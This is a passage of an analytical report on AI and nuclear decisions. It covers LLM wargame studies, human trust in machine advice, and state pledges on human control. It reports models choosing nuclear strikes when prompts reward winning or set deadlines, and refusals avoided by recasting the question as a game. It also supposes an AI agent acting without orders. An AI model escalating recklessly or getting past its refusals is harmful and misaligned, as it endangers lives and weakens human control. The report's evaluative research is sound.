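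A second experiment used Claude Sonnet, with its side already ahead. Given an English prompt, the model launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Translation errors in the prompt cannot explain the difference, because both prompts were in English. With no instruction about reasoning, the launch rate in English was 40 per cent, so telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

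When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often wrote about moral consequences and millions of lives. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English ones do, citing a family of Japanese words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs. His explanation is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Whatever the cause, two allied staffs could give the same model the same facts in their own languages and get opposite advice.

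### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the design of the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, with five options | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play the leader of an invented state | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play the same leader with limited time | 100% of games |
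| Touchent | Advise a state that must win and cannot suffer retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

The two middle rows come from games, in which a model has many chances to use a weapon, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The first and last rows both count single answers, so this difference does not explain the gap between them.

None of these numbers alone establishes GPT-5.2's true attitude to nuclear war. In Touchent's scenario, launching is the best move under the rules, and the prompt presents the exercise as an academic game. A model that launches there may have understood the task correctly, just as many people who would never order a nuclear strike use nuclear weapons in computer games. But a government could also, perhaps without noticing, give a model instructions that reward winning, and the result shows how little restraint would then remain.

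The form of the question also affects whether a model answers. Touchent used a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues gave models a list of options and asked for advice on real countries, and got only six refusals in about 380,000 responses. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, since users can often avoid them by rephrasing the request.

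Playing a leader is also different from advising one. Payne assigned his models personalities. One leader was cautious and intellectual, and the other was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, so Gemini was partly following its script when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but not that any of them would give reckless advice to somebody else.

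A fixed list of answers can also leave out advice that real advisers could give, such as waiting, talking privately to the adversary or finding out more. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. Those 14 arms control answers all proposed cooperation with conditions, so the original choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had made the models look more rigid than they were. The original list seems to have distorted the escalation results much less.

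### Results on newer models

All of these models now have successors, and none of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may be more careful, but the results so far give no reason to assume so. The 2025 study found that better reasoning did not solve the problem, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every deadline game even though it was one of the best models at the time. The conflicting results of Astra's cyber tests are another reason for caution.

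Some tendencies may last from one generation of models to the next. Payne sees a parallel with his earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Google's older model played ruthlessly there too, and OpenAI's older models cooperated even when opponents exploited them. Old results can also stay relevant because armed forces are slow to replace software, as the Pentagon has been with its target database.

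### What a good test of an adviser would measure

An adviser has to tell a leader what is known, what the adversary may do next and what the options are. Most of these experiments measured only which option a model preferred. That preference may be the least useful thing to know, since officials could forbid a model to recommend anything and still rely on it for facts, forecasts and options.

Payne did measure how well the models predicted their opponents' actions. About two-thirds of Claude's forecasts came close to the action that followed, compared with 59 per cent of GPT-5.2's and about half of Gemini's. The errors that mattered most are not visible in these averages. Twice, Gemini had evidence that GPT-5.2 might be about to strike, noted the danger, predicted restraint anyway and lost on that turn. A test for advisers should therefore score forecasts at turning points separately, because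 a model can do well on average by predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

A better test would also check whether the advice changes when the facts change, and only then. Rewording the question, translating it or asking it again should not alter the advice, but the discovery that a report of missile movements rests on one misread photograph should. A model whose advice stayed the same after that correction would be consistent but dangerous. Testers could plant such errors and record whether the model's answers identify them, state the degree of uncertainty and suggest a way to check.

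People should answer the same questions as the models, so that their answers can be compared. Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether agreement on 43 per cent of the questions is worse than officials would manage, or whether experts would recommend nuclear threats less often than the models. Payne's tournament had no human players either. He argues that the taboo against nuclear use influences the models less than it influences people, but he also points out that the taboo has only had to survive the crises that actually happened, few of which were severe.

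The test should also cover the whole system that officials would use, not just the model. Jensen and colleagues warn that instructions, documents and software tools can all change how a model behaves. Even then, a good score would not show that the model improves a staff's decisions, because those also depend on how people respond to its advice.

### The case for models in wargames

Payne does not think LLMs should make nuclear decisions, and says no one proposes it. He values his simulation as a research tool. Wargames with senior officials are expensive and slow, so researchers see only a few versions of each crisis. Models could play thousands, and researchers could change one detail at a time, such as the size of an arsenal or the wording of an alliance promise, to see where the games diverge.

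A military staff could use such games to look for paths to escalation that it had missed. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory with a turn to spare and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Even a staff that doubts the simulation's realism can ask whether its own plan would put an adversary in the same position, with a deadline approaching and nothing left to lose. The staff has weeks to consider the answer, and would lose little time if the idea turned out to be poor.

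This defence justifies using the games to find possibilities, but not to estimate how likely they are. Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 games, but that is not evidence of the odds of their use in a real crisis. Running 10,000 games under the same rules would give a much more precise figure that was just as irrelevant to those odds. The danger is that somebody will present the figure in a briefing as an estimate of the real risk.

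Payne also says the tool needs calibration against human behaviour, and this will be difficult. He reports that the models' play supports ideas about threats and escalation from the Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. But he thinks the models' skills probably come in part from the strategic literature in their training data. If a model trained on Kahn's work behaves as Kahn expected, that is only weak evidence that Kahn was right about governments. The shortage of real cases that Shanahan described is also a problem here.

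Using a model to play the adversary carries a similar risk. An officer who practised against GLM as North Korea would face nuclear threats far more often than one who practised against Claude, which recommended a nuclear option for North Korea in only 14 per cent of answers. Neither officer would know which model was closer to the real North Korea. Staffs could reduce the risk by using several models and having regional specialists play the adversary in some of the games. If the specialists kept offering compromises that the models never considered, the staff would know that its simulation was leaving out one way crises end.

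## How do people use machine advice under pressure?

The effect of a machine's advice depends on whether people accept it. Armed forces have accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two friendly-fire accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to faults in the software that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and to crews' habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

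The Patriot crews showed automation bias, which can lead people to act on wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The Vincennes crew showed algorithm aversion, which means trusting one's own judgement over a machine's output even when the machine is more reliable. In a missile alert, either tendency could lead to war or leave a country unprepared for an attack.

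| The machine's output | If it is wrong and people accept it | If it is right and people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is under way | They may retaliate against a false alarm | They may ignore a real attack |
| No attack is under way | They may miss a real attack | They may retaliate against an attack they only fear |

Distrusting a machine isn't always cautious. Stanislav Petrov overruled a computer when he dismissed its warning of an attack, but the Vincennes crew overruled one because they believed they were under attack.

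### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Suppose a model gives advice 100 times and is right 90 times. Its users accept 95 per cent of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, so on average they accept 9.5 wrong answers and reject 4.5 right ones. After their commander warns them not to trust the model, they accept only 70 per cent. They now accept 7 wrong answers and reject 27 right ones, so the warning has prevented 2.5 errors but caused 22.5 new ones.

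A general warning could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which is plausible for a false report of a nuclear attack. But it would be much better to help people tell right advice from wrong, because that can reduce both errors.

Making an aid more accurate can also make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In an older experiment, which Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged and followed its wrong prompts even when fully reliable instruments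 contradicted them.

A more accurate machine may still be the better choice even if people catch fewer of its errors. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people catch half its errors, 5 per cent of its answers mislead them. If a better model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and people catch none of its errors, only 1 per cent of its answers mislead them. In the second case, however, the human check that officials promise the public would contribute nothing.

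### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

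After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They also decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. Skill at the task mattered too, as people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

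These figures measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to do so. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to accept help. The 16 per cent rate might reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The study's appendix gives some support to good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice with nearly 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for those with less.

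### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the survey group. Among the easier rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

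The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public responded about equally to both. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising, compared with the public's 52. They also took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

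The study's other main result is less reliable. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the totals suggest that this count includes people who already agreed with the algorithm. The cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the study counts 516, although the advice should have contradicted the cadet in only some of them. Because "following" advice meant switching, a cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. This problem does not undermine the finding about wrong advice, because the cadets were right at first more often than the other group, so wrong advice contradicted them more often, and they still followed it less.

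One study of serving military personnel found more distrust of AI than trust in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments that tested a rebuilt version of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, but gives no effect sizes. If distrust grows with the number of lives at risk, it might be greater still in a nuclear crisis, but that would be a long extrapolation from single strikes.

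Senior officers seem to trust AI a little more when it performs better. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 1 in invented scenarios of a large war. Average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it operated under international regulation. These ratings show what officers think they would trust, and they might behave differently during a real alert.

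People may also ignore the tools altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* says its experiments cast doubt on a belief shared by optimists and pessimists that military personnel will pay attention to AI advice once they have it.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

To judge whether explaining an AI's advice helps people, researchers have to count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often people agree with an AI reveals little unless one also knows when the AI was right. An explanation that raises agreement from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, may only have made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it is correct.

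Attempts to help people judge when to follow AI advice have had mixed results so far. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence in each answer significantly improved their ability to follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, and people still tended to follow wrong advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received analysis written by an LLM while they predicted incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy, or to how often they followed wrong advice or ignored correct advice.

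In the Israeli experiments, explaining the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is useful if the recommendations were right, but the abstract does not report whether people also became more likely to accept wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favoured designs that make people check the output independently.

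Confidence scores also have to be accurate, and nobody can confirm that a warning model's score for a nuclear attack is. Showing officers "97 per cent" could be worse than showing no score, because they might treat it as a measured success rate.

### How far a survey is from a nuclear alert

In the aircraft experiments, participants faced no penalty for mistakes, and the cadets received extra marks worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part. Each person worked alone and could usually find the right answer by looking at the tail and wings. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice its mistakes. Officers who watch for missiles see almost only quiet days and harmless launches, and people are more likely to stop checking in conditions like these.

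The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the adviser's, whereas an officer whose screen already shows "attack probable" has no earlier answer to defend. The studies could not measure errors of omission either, the kind a warning model would cause by missing a real launch, because everyone who had a chance to reconsider had received advice.

A leader's situation resembles these experiments even less. The President normally hears from a general, who heard from a duty officer, who looked at a screen. If nobody mentions the software, the President can only decide how much to trust the general. The experiments therefore apply better to duty officers and analysts than to heads of state. They show that training and skill probably affect how people use advice, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often anyone would accept a false nuclear warning.

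### Can anyone learn how much to trust the machine?

Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people first overtrust a technology, then undertrust it, and finally trust it as much as its performance warrants. He sees experience as the main remedy for too much or too little trust. He calls undertrust a "trust gap" and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although faster breech-loading ones already worked well.

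A trust gap could be dangerous in a nuclear alert, because frightened officers might disregard software that had correctly recognised a false alarm and believe in an attack anyway. Horowitz also thinks a small gap could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias, but that benefit applies when the software reports an attack.

Horowitz admits the model is a simplification. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a wave of excitement and disappointment, and an early accident can set adoption back. He also co-wrote both aircraft studies, so the theory and some of its best evidence come from overlapping teams. Those studies compare people with different backgrounds at one moment and do not follow individuals as they gain experience.

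The theory also holds only if people see the machine succeed and fail often enough to learn from it. Duty officers may see enough ordinary events for this. A crew that sees dozens of test launches a year, as American crews did around 1980, can learn how well a model classifies them. Serious false alarms are much rarer. Brzezinski's count works out to one every two or three years, so an officer might see one or none during a posting. Nobody has seen how the model responds to a real attack.

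Leaders would have even less experience to learn from. Suppose a crisis-advice tool is right 80 per cent of the time. It has a 33 per cent chance of being right in five crises in a row, and a leader who saw this could easily conclude that it never fails. A much better tool, right 95 per cent of the time, has a 23 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five crises, and the leader might then give up on it. Few leaders face five nuclear crises, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before a second crisis occurred.

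Everyday use of AI could give officials the wrong experience for judging its advice in a crisis. An official who has used an LLM for hundreds of summaries has learned how well it summarises documents, but not how well it judges an adversary's intentions. Horowitz and Kahn found evidence that people with some familiarity with AI may be the most inclined to trust it. Horowitz expects people's judgement to improve as they become more familiar with algorithms. He is probably right about routine work, but because crises are rare, people will have to prepare for them through exercises.

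### Who gets the minutes that AI saves?

Horowitz suggests that recognising a missile launch faster could give leaders more time to think. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. He expects people under time pressure to rely more on intuition, so a few extra minutes might allow some deliberate reasoning.

The idea that AI gives people more time to think is most plausible for a missile warning, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and faster software does not change it. In a conventional war, the deadline depends partly on how fast the enemy acts. If both sides use AI to plan and strike faster, neither may gain any time to think. Horowitz warns that a state that fears losing such a war very quickly might adopt launch on warning or let local commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders.

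The organisation's goals matter as well. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says decision-support systems may affect warfare by shaping how people respond to recommendations and by increasing the speed and scale at which armed forces can find and attack lawful targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns of less room for deliberation if commanders measure success by speed and scale. Neither source reports an experiment, but the campaign in Iran fits this concern, since the time saved there seems to have gone into more strikes.

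A nuclear staff could face similar pressure. If software drafts strike options in two minutes, advisers may expect the President to decide sooner, even though the missiles would arrive no earlier. Governments could guard against this by basing the deadline for a decision on when further delay would do real harm, rather than on when the options are ready.

### What could a leader check in ten minutes?

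Ten minutes would be generous in a missile alert, since the White House in 1979 expected a President to have between three and seven. But several people can work at once. A leader and four advisers might manage the following:

- The warning commander reports what each sensor has detected by itself, before mentioning any combined score, and whether the missiles should be visible to radar yet.
- A second officer telephones another command post to find out whether its screens show the same thing, and asks about software tests, exercises and announced rocket launches.
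- An intelligence adviser opens the original photograph or report behind the most alarming claim, and checks whether other reports merely repeat it.
- A diplomat calls the other government, which may not answer.
- The leader asks what would be lost by waiting. If submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, the answer may be much less than the briefing implies.

These checks all examine the evidence around the model. In ten minutes, nobody could establish whether the model's training data were sound, whether an intruder had altered the model, or whether its confidence scores were meaningful. Somebody has to answer those questions beforehand and give the leader the result in a sentence, such as "this program has never been tested on a mass attack".

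Even these modest checks require preparation. The photograph must be one or two clicks away from the claim, and the officer needs to know which number to call. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a person's last-minute override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistake, because time is short and information is incomplete. This is a reason to do as much checking as possible early, but not to remove the late check, since Petrov made a good objection with only minutes to decide.

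### Four remedies

Designers and commanders could make good use of machine advice more likely in several ways. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time needed during the crisis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People record their own assessment before they see the machine's | Under a minute, if they do it while the software runs | The 2025 review favours independent checking. Both aircraft studies used this order but had no machine-first group for comparison |
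| One adviser has the job of arguing against the machine | One or two minutes | None of these experiments tested it |
| The display shows how uncertain the machine is | Seconds | It helped in *Engaging with AI*, but people still followed some wrong advice |
| Exercises include deliberate machine errors | None | Indirect: people seem to check more when an aid's accuracy varies |

If officers record their own assessment before seeing the machine's answer, that answer can't influence their assessment, and they have something to compare it with. But people may defend their first answer out of pride. Asking them to write down a probability instead of a yes or no might help, since moving from 30 to 60 per cent feels less like admitting a mistake. The first answer is also not really independent if the officer has already read an AI-written intelligence summary that morning.

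Assigning someone to argue against the machine's answer is meant to stop a group from accepting it just because nobody wants to object. If the KGB's London officers had been formally required to state the opposing case, Moscow might have heard their private doubts. But colleagues may ignore an objection if they know it is somebody's job to make one. The dissenter would be more useful with a specific task, such as finding the best innocent explanation for an alarm and naming one observation that would rule it out. The dissenter should also have to argue that there is an attack when the machine reports none, or the practice will only make people more sceptical of alarms.

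Displaying uncertainty is the cheapest and quickest of these measures, but it depends on the machine's own estimate. A display could also state what kinds of data the developers tested the model on and flag any input unlike them, which would give officers a reason to doubt a confident answer based on that input.

Exercises seem the most promising way to improve how officers use machine advice, because officers can practise repeatedly and find out afterwards whether they were right. Commanders could also measure how often officers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. In many cases the machine should be right and the officers' first impression wrong, because an exercise in which the machine is always wrong would only teach officers to distrust it. In some cases the machine should miss a launch and raise no alarm, to test whether officers notice the launch themselves.

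It is hard to choose how often the machine should make mistakes in training exercises. If it fails in a third of exercises but only once in a thousand real cases, officers may learn to reject good advice. If it fails as rarely as it does in service, they will almost never practise catching a mistake. Instructors could plant frequent errors and tell trainees that the real rate is much lower. They would also have to keep simulated attacks off operational screens, since test data that reached live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979. The leader would have to attend too, because a leader without this training could still overrule staff who have learned to question the software.

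## Do existing pledges and rules cover these uses?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in what people must control. Some cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the information behind that decision, where AI is most likely to have an influence. None of the texts compared here requires officials to record AI's part in an assessment or to practise catching AI's mistakes.

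### "Informing" and "critical"

The US Department of Defense made the widest American pledge in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, promising that a person would be "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers what happens after an order, such as authentication and launch. "Informing" covers what the President learns before deciding, such as an officer's judgement that missiles are on their way or a briefing on strike options.

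The department does not define "critical", which makes the rule hard to apply. In the invented crisis over the misread satellite image, nobody at dawn would have called the labelling of one photograph critical, but by evening the only line on the leader's slide was based on that label. To apply the rule in time, somebody would have had to know at dawn how important the photograph would become.

Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the scope of "the loop" is also unclear. It plainly includes the decision to launch, but he is unsure whether it includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. The word "informing" suggests that it includes at least some of this work, but does not specify what the person has to do. An analyst who approves hundreds of labels a day without opening the pictures is arguably in the loop. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful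 human control", which also have no fixed definition but make people ask what the human is there for.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons for now, while all other members give them up. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. Human control requires more than having a person in the loop. As Shanahan notes, the paper does not mention AI, so the promise also applies to ordinary software, such as the kind that showed a false attack in 1979.

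The same paper contains a promise about time, which may matter more for decision support. The three governments say they have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If advisers hurried a leader because the options were ready early, the government would arguably have broken this promise, even though a person was still in control.

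Later American texts are narrower. The Biden administration invited other countries to join a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines. According to Shanahan, an early draft repeated the language about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The final version relies on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", which Lin says each government can interpret for itself.

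In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in a footnote to its policy memo, Congress states a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" when others carry out the President's decisions on nuclear use. That wording applies only after the President has decided, so it would not rule out the automated chain that Lin imagines, from the first satellite signal to a recommendation on the leader's desk. The posture review is worded more broadly, but it is executive policy, which a later administration can replace without asking Congress.

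### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The account from China's state news agency, which Lin quotes, added the words "instead of AI".

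In either version, a leader who decides alone complies fully, even if software wrote the briefing and ranked the options. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, a pledge that could apply to almost every use in this field but rules out none of them.

The narrow promise was probably possible because it required both governments to give up so little. Neither was known to want a machine to order a launch. Shanahan still values the agreement as a first step, and thinks formal treaties to keep AI out of launch decisions are unlikely in the near term. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI, which would be an obvious place to extend the 2024 promise to the warning and intelligence that a leader relies on.

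China's arms-control white paper of November 2025, in the English text from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This passage concerns military AI in general, and China does not specify which weapons are relevant. They may well include nuclear missiles, but a satellite that looks for launchers or an LLM that summarises intelligence is not a weapons system in the usual sense.

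Beijing also says in the white paper that it wants military AI to help maintain strategic stability and prevent arms races. This principle could cover more uses. For example, a programme to find another country's missile submarines might violate it even if people controlled every step. But the principle includes no test for deciding which programmes undermine stability, and each state is likely to think its own do not.

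### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, covers more than the decision to launch. Its main paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that contain AI. The demand therefore accepts that these systems may contain AI. It covers the radars, warning satellites and message networks that belong to NC3, but not adjacent systems.

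The committee vote was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that all the nuclear weapon states opposed it or abstained. Such General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so states with nuclear weapons can ignore the demand.

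The United States voted against the resolution, although the demand resembles its own 2022 pledge. A government may be willing to follow a practice but not to let others demand it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to President Trump's wish to win a race for dominance in AI. American diplomats had complained that a separate resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

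That separate resolution set up informal talks in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States as the opponents. Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their reluctance over the nuclear resolution did not extend to discussing military AI in general.

The table compares how far each text plausibly reaches.

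| Text | What people must control | Missile warning | Strike options | Intelligence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Yes | Yes | Only if "critical" |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Similar actions, for each state's own decisions | Yes | Yes | Only if "critical" |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, at the political level | No | No | No |
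| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | Execution of the President's decisions | No | No | No |
| China's white paper, 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | NC3 systems | Yes | If the software is part of NC3 | If the software is part of NC3 |

Apart from the UN resolution, none of these texts applies to Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. None of them clearly restricts hunting for another state's missiles, breaking into its networks or spreading fakes during a crisis, because a person can order any of these while keeping AI under human control.

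Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI told Inter Press Service (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, 2026) that states broadly agree on keeping human control but not on how to define it or put it into practice. He would like the nuclear weapon states to recognise the principle formally and spell out what it involves. Spelling it out would be more useful than formal recognition, since another general endorsement would leave words like "critical" as vague as they are now. RSIS sees the UN resolution as a platform for such talks, but *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues that rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons will limit what the resolution can achieve.

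### Can anyone verify a limit on AI?

If the United States and China each feared that the other would use AI to find its submarines, they might consider a treaty banning this use. Lin thinks such a treaty would fail because neither country could check that the other was complying.

Satellite images cannot show computer code, and inspectors could not be sure what it was for. Most AI work is civilian, and a determined state could disguise the purpose of a military program. For example, a model that counts lorries for a transport ministry may need little change to detect missile launchers. An agreement would also require each side to give up tools with many legitimate uses. Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual agreements to remove this threat.

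In a paper for a February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts AI hardware with nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors have a rough figure for how much of either is significant. No comparable amount of computing power marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. Private companies also make and own most of the hardware, whereas states have monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

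Lin's argument is strong against a ban on software, but a treaty could also limit the sensors that a tracking system needs. A state would need a great many radar satellites to follow mobile launchers everywhere, and thousands of microphones to monitor an ocean. Other states can count satellites, so they could agree on limits for some of these sensors without restricting the software. Such a treaty would cover only part of the problem, because radar satellites also have civilian uses and microphones on the seabed are much harder to count.

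States have also made promises about where their missiles are aimed. The US Department of Defense says that American strategic missiles are aimed at the open ocean from day to day. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Russia declared in 1994 that they would not target each other with strategic nuclear weapons, China and the United States made a similar declaration in 1998, and all five nuclear weapon states did so jointly in 2000. Other governments cannot verify these promises, because a missile's target is a computer setting that they cannot inspect and that the owner can change back.

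These declarations have probably reassured very few military planners, which supports Lin. But aiming at the ocean makes a missile launched by accident much less likely to hit a city, even if no one trusts the declarations. Some restraint in AI works the same way. A state that keeps separate lines from its radars and satellites to its officers is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its adversary knows about them.

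Lin supports this kind of self-restraint and welcomes unofficial talks between experts from rival states, so he and the advocates of confidence-building measures disagree less than they might seem to. Full verification is necessary when cheating would give one side a military advantage over the other, but it matters much less when a state protects itself by keeping its promise.

Notification is easier to check than a limit. If a state announces a rocket launch for Tuesday morning, other states can check by radar whether a rocket goes up then. Russia's alert in 1995 might never have reached Boris Yeltsin if the radar crews had received Norway's launch notice. China says in its white paper that it already notifies other states when its spacecraft re-enter the atmosphere.

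A government could likewise report that one of its AI agents had acted without orders and describe what the agent had done. The other government could compare this description with the traces in its own network. A match would help engineers remove the agent and give both sides something specific to discuss, though it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental. This would work best if they had agreed beforehand on what to report and how soon.

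The sixty or so experts at the Federation's roundtable doubted that governments could build an AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system. They thought small steps were more plausible, such as voluntary commitments and recurring talks among specialists. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Inter Press Service that he wanted "enforceable" agreements as well as shared technical standards. Lin's objection applies mainly to enforceable agreements, since nobody can enforce a limit without being able to detect violations. A state that promises restraint still cannot prove to its rival that it has no tracking software, so the rival may continue to fear that it does.

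### Would disclosure have caught the mistake?

Most of the practical proposals concern a state's own use of AI, so they do not require foreign inspectors. They can be judged by the mistakes they would have caught.

Shanahan wants intelligence assessments that support nuclear options to disclose any generative AI used in preparing them. A simple label would soon become much less informative. If staff used an LLM for three in every ten reports, an assessment drawing on ten such reports would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that involved an LLM. Nearly every assessment would then carry the label, and leaders would learn to ignore it.

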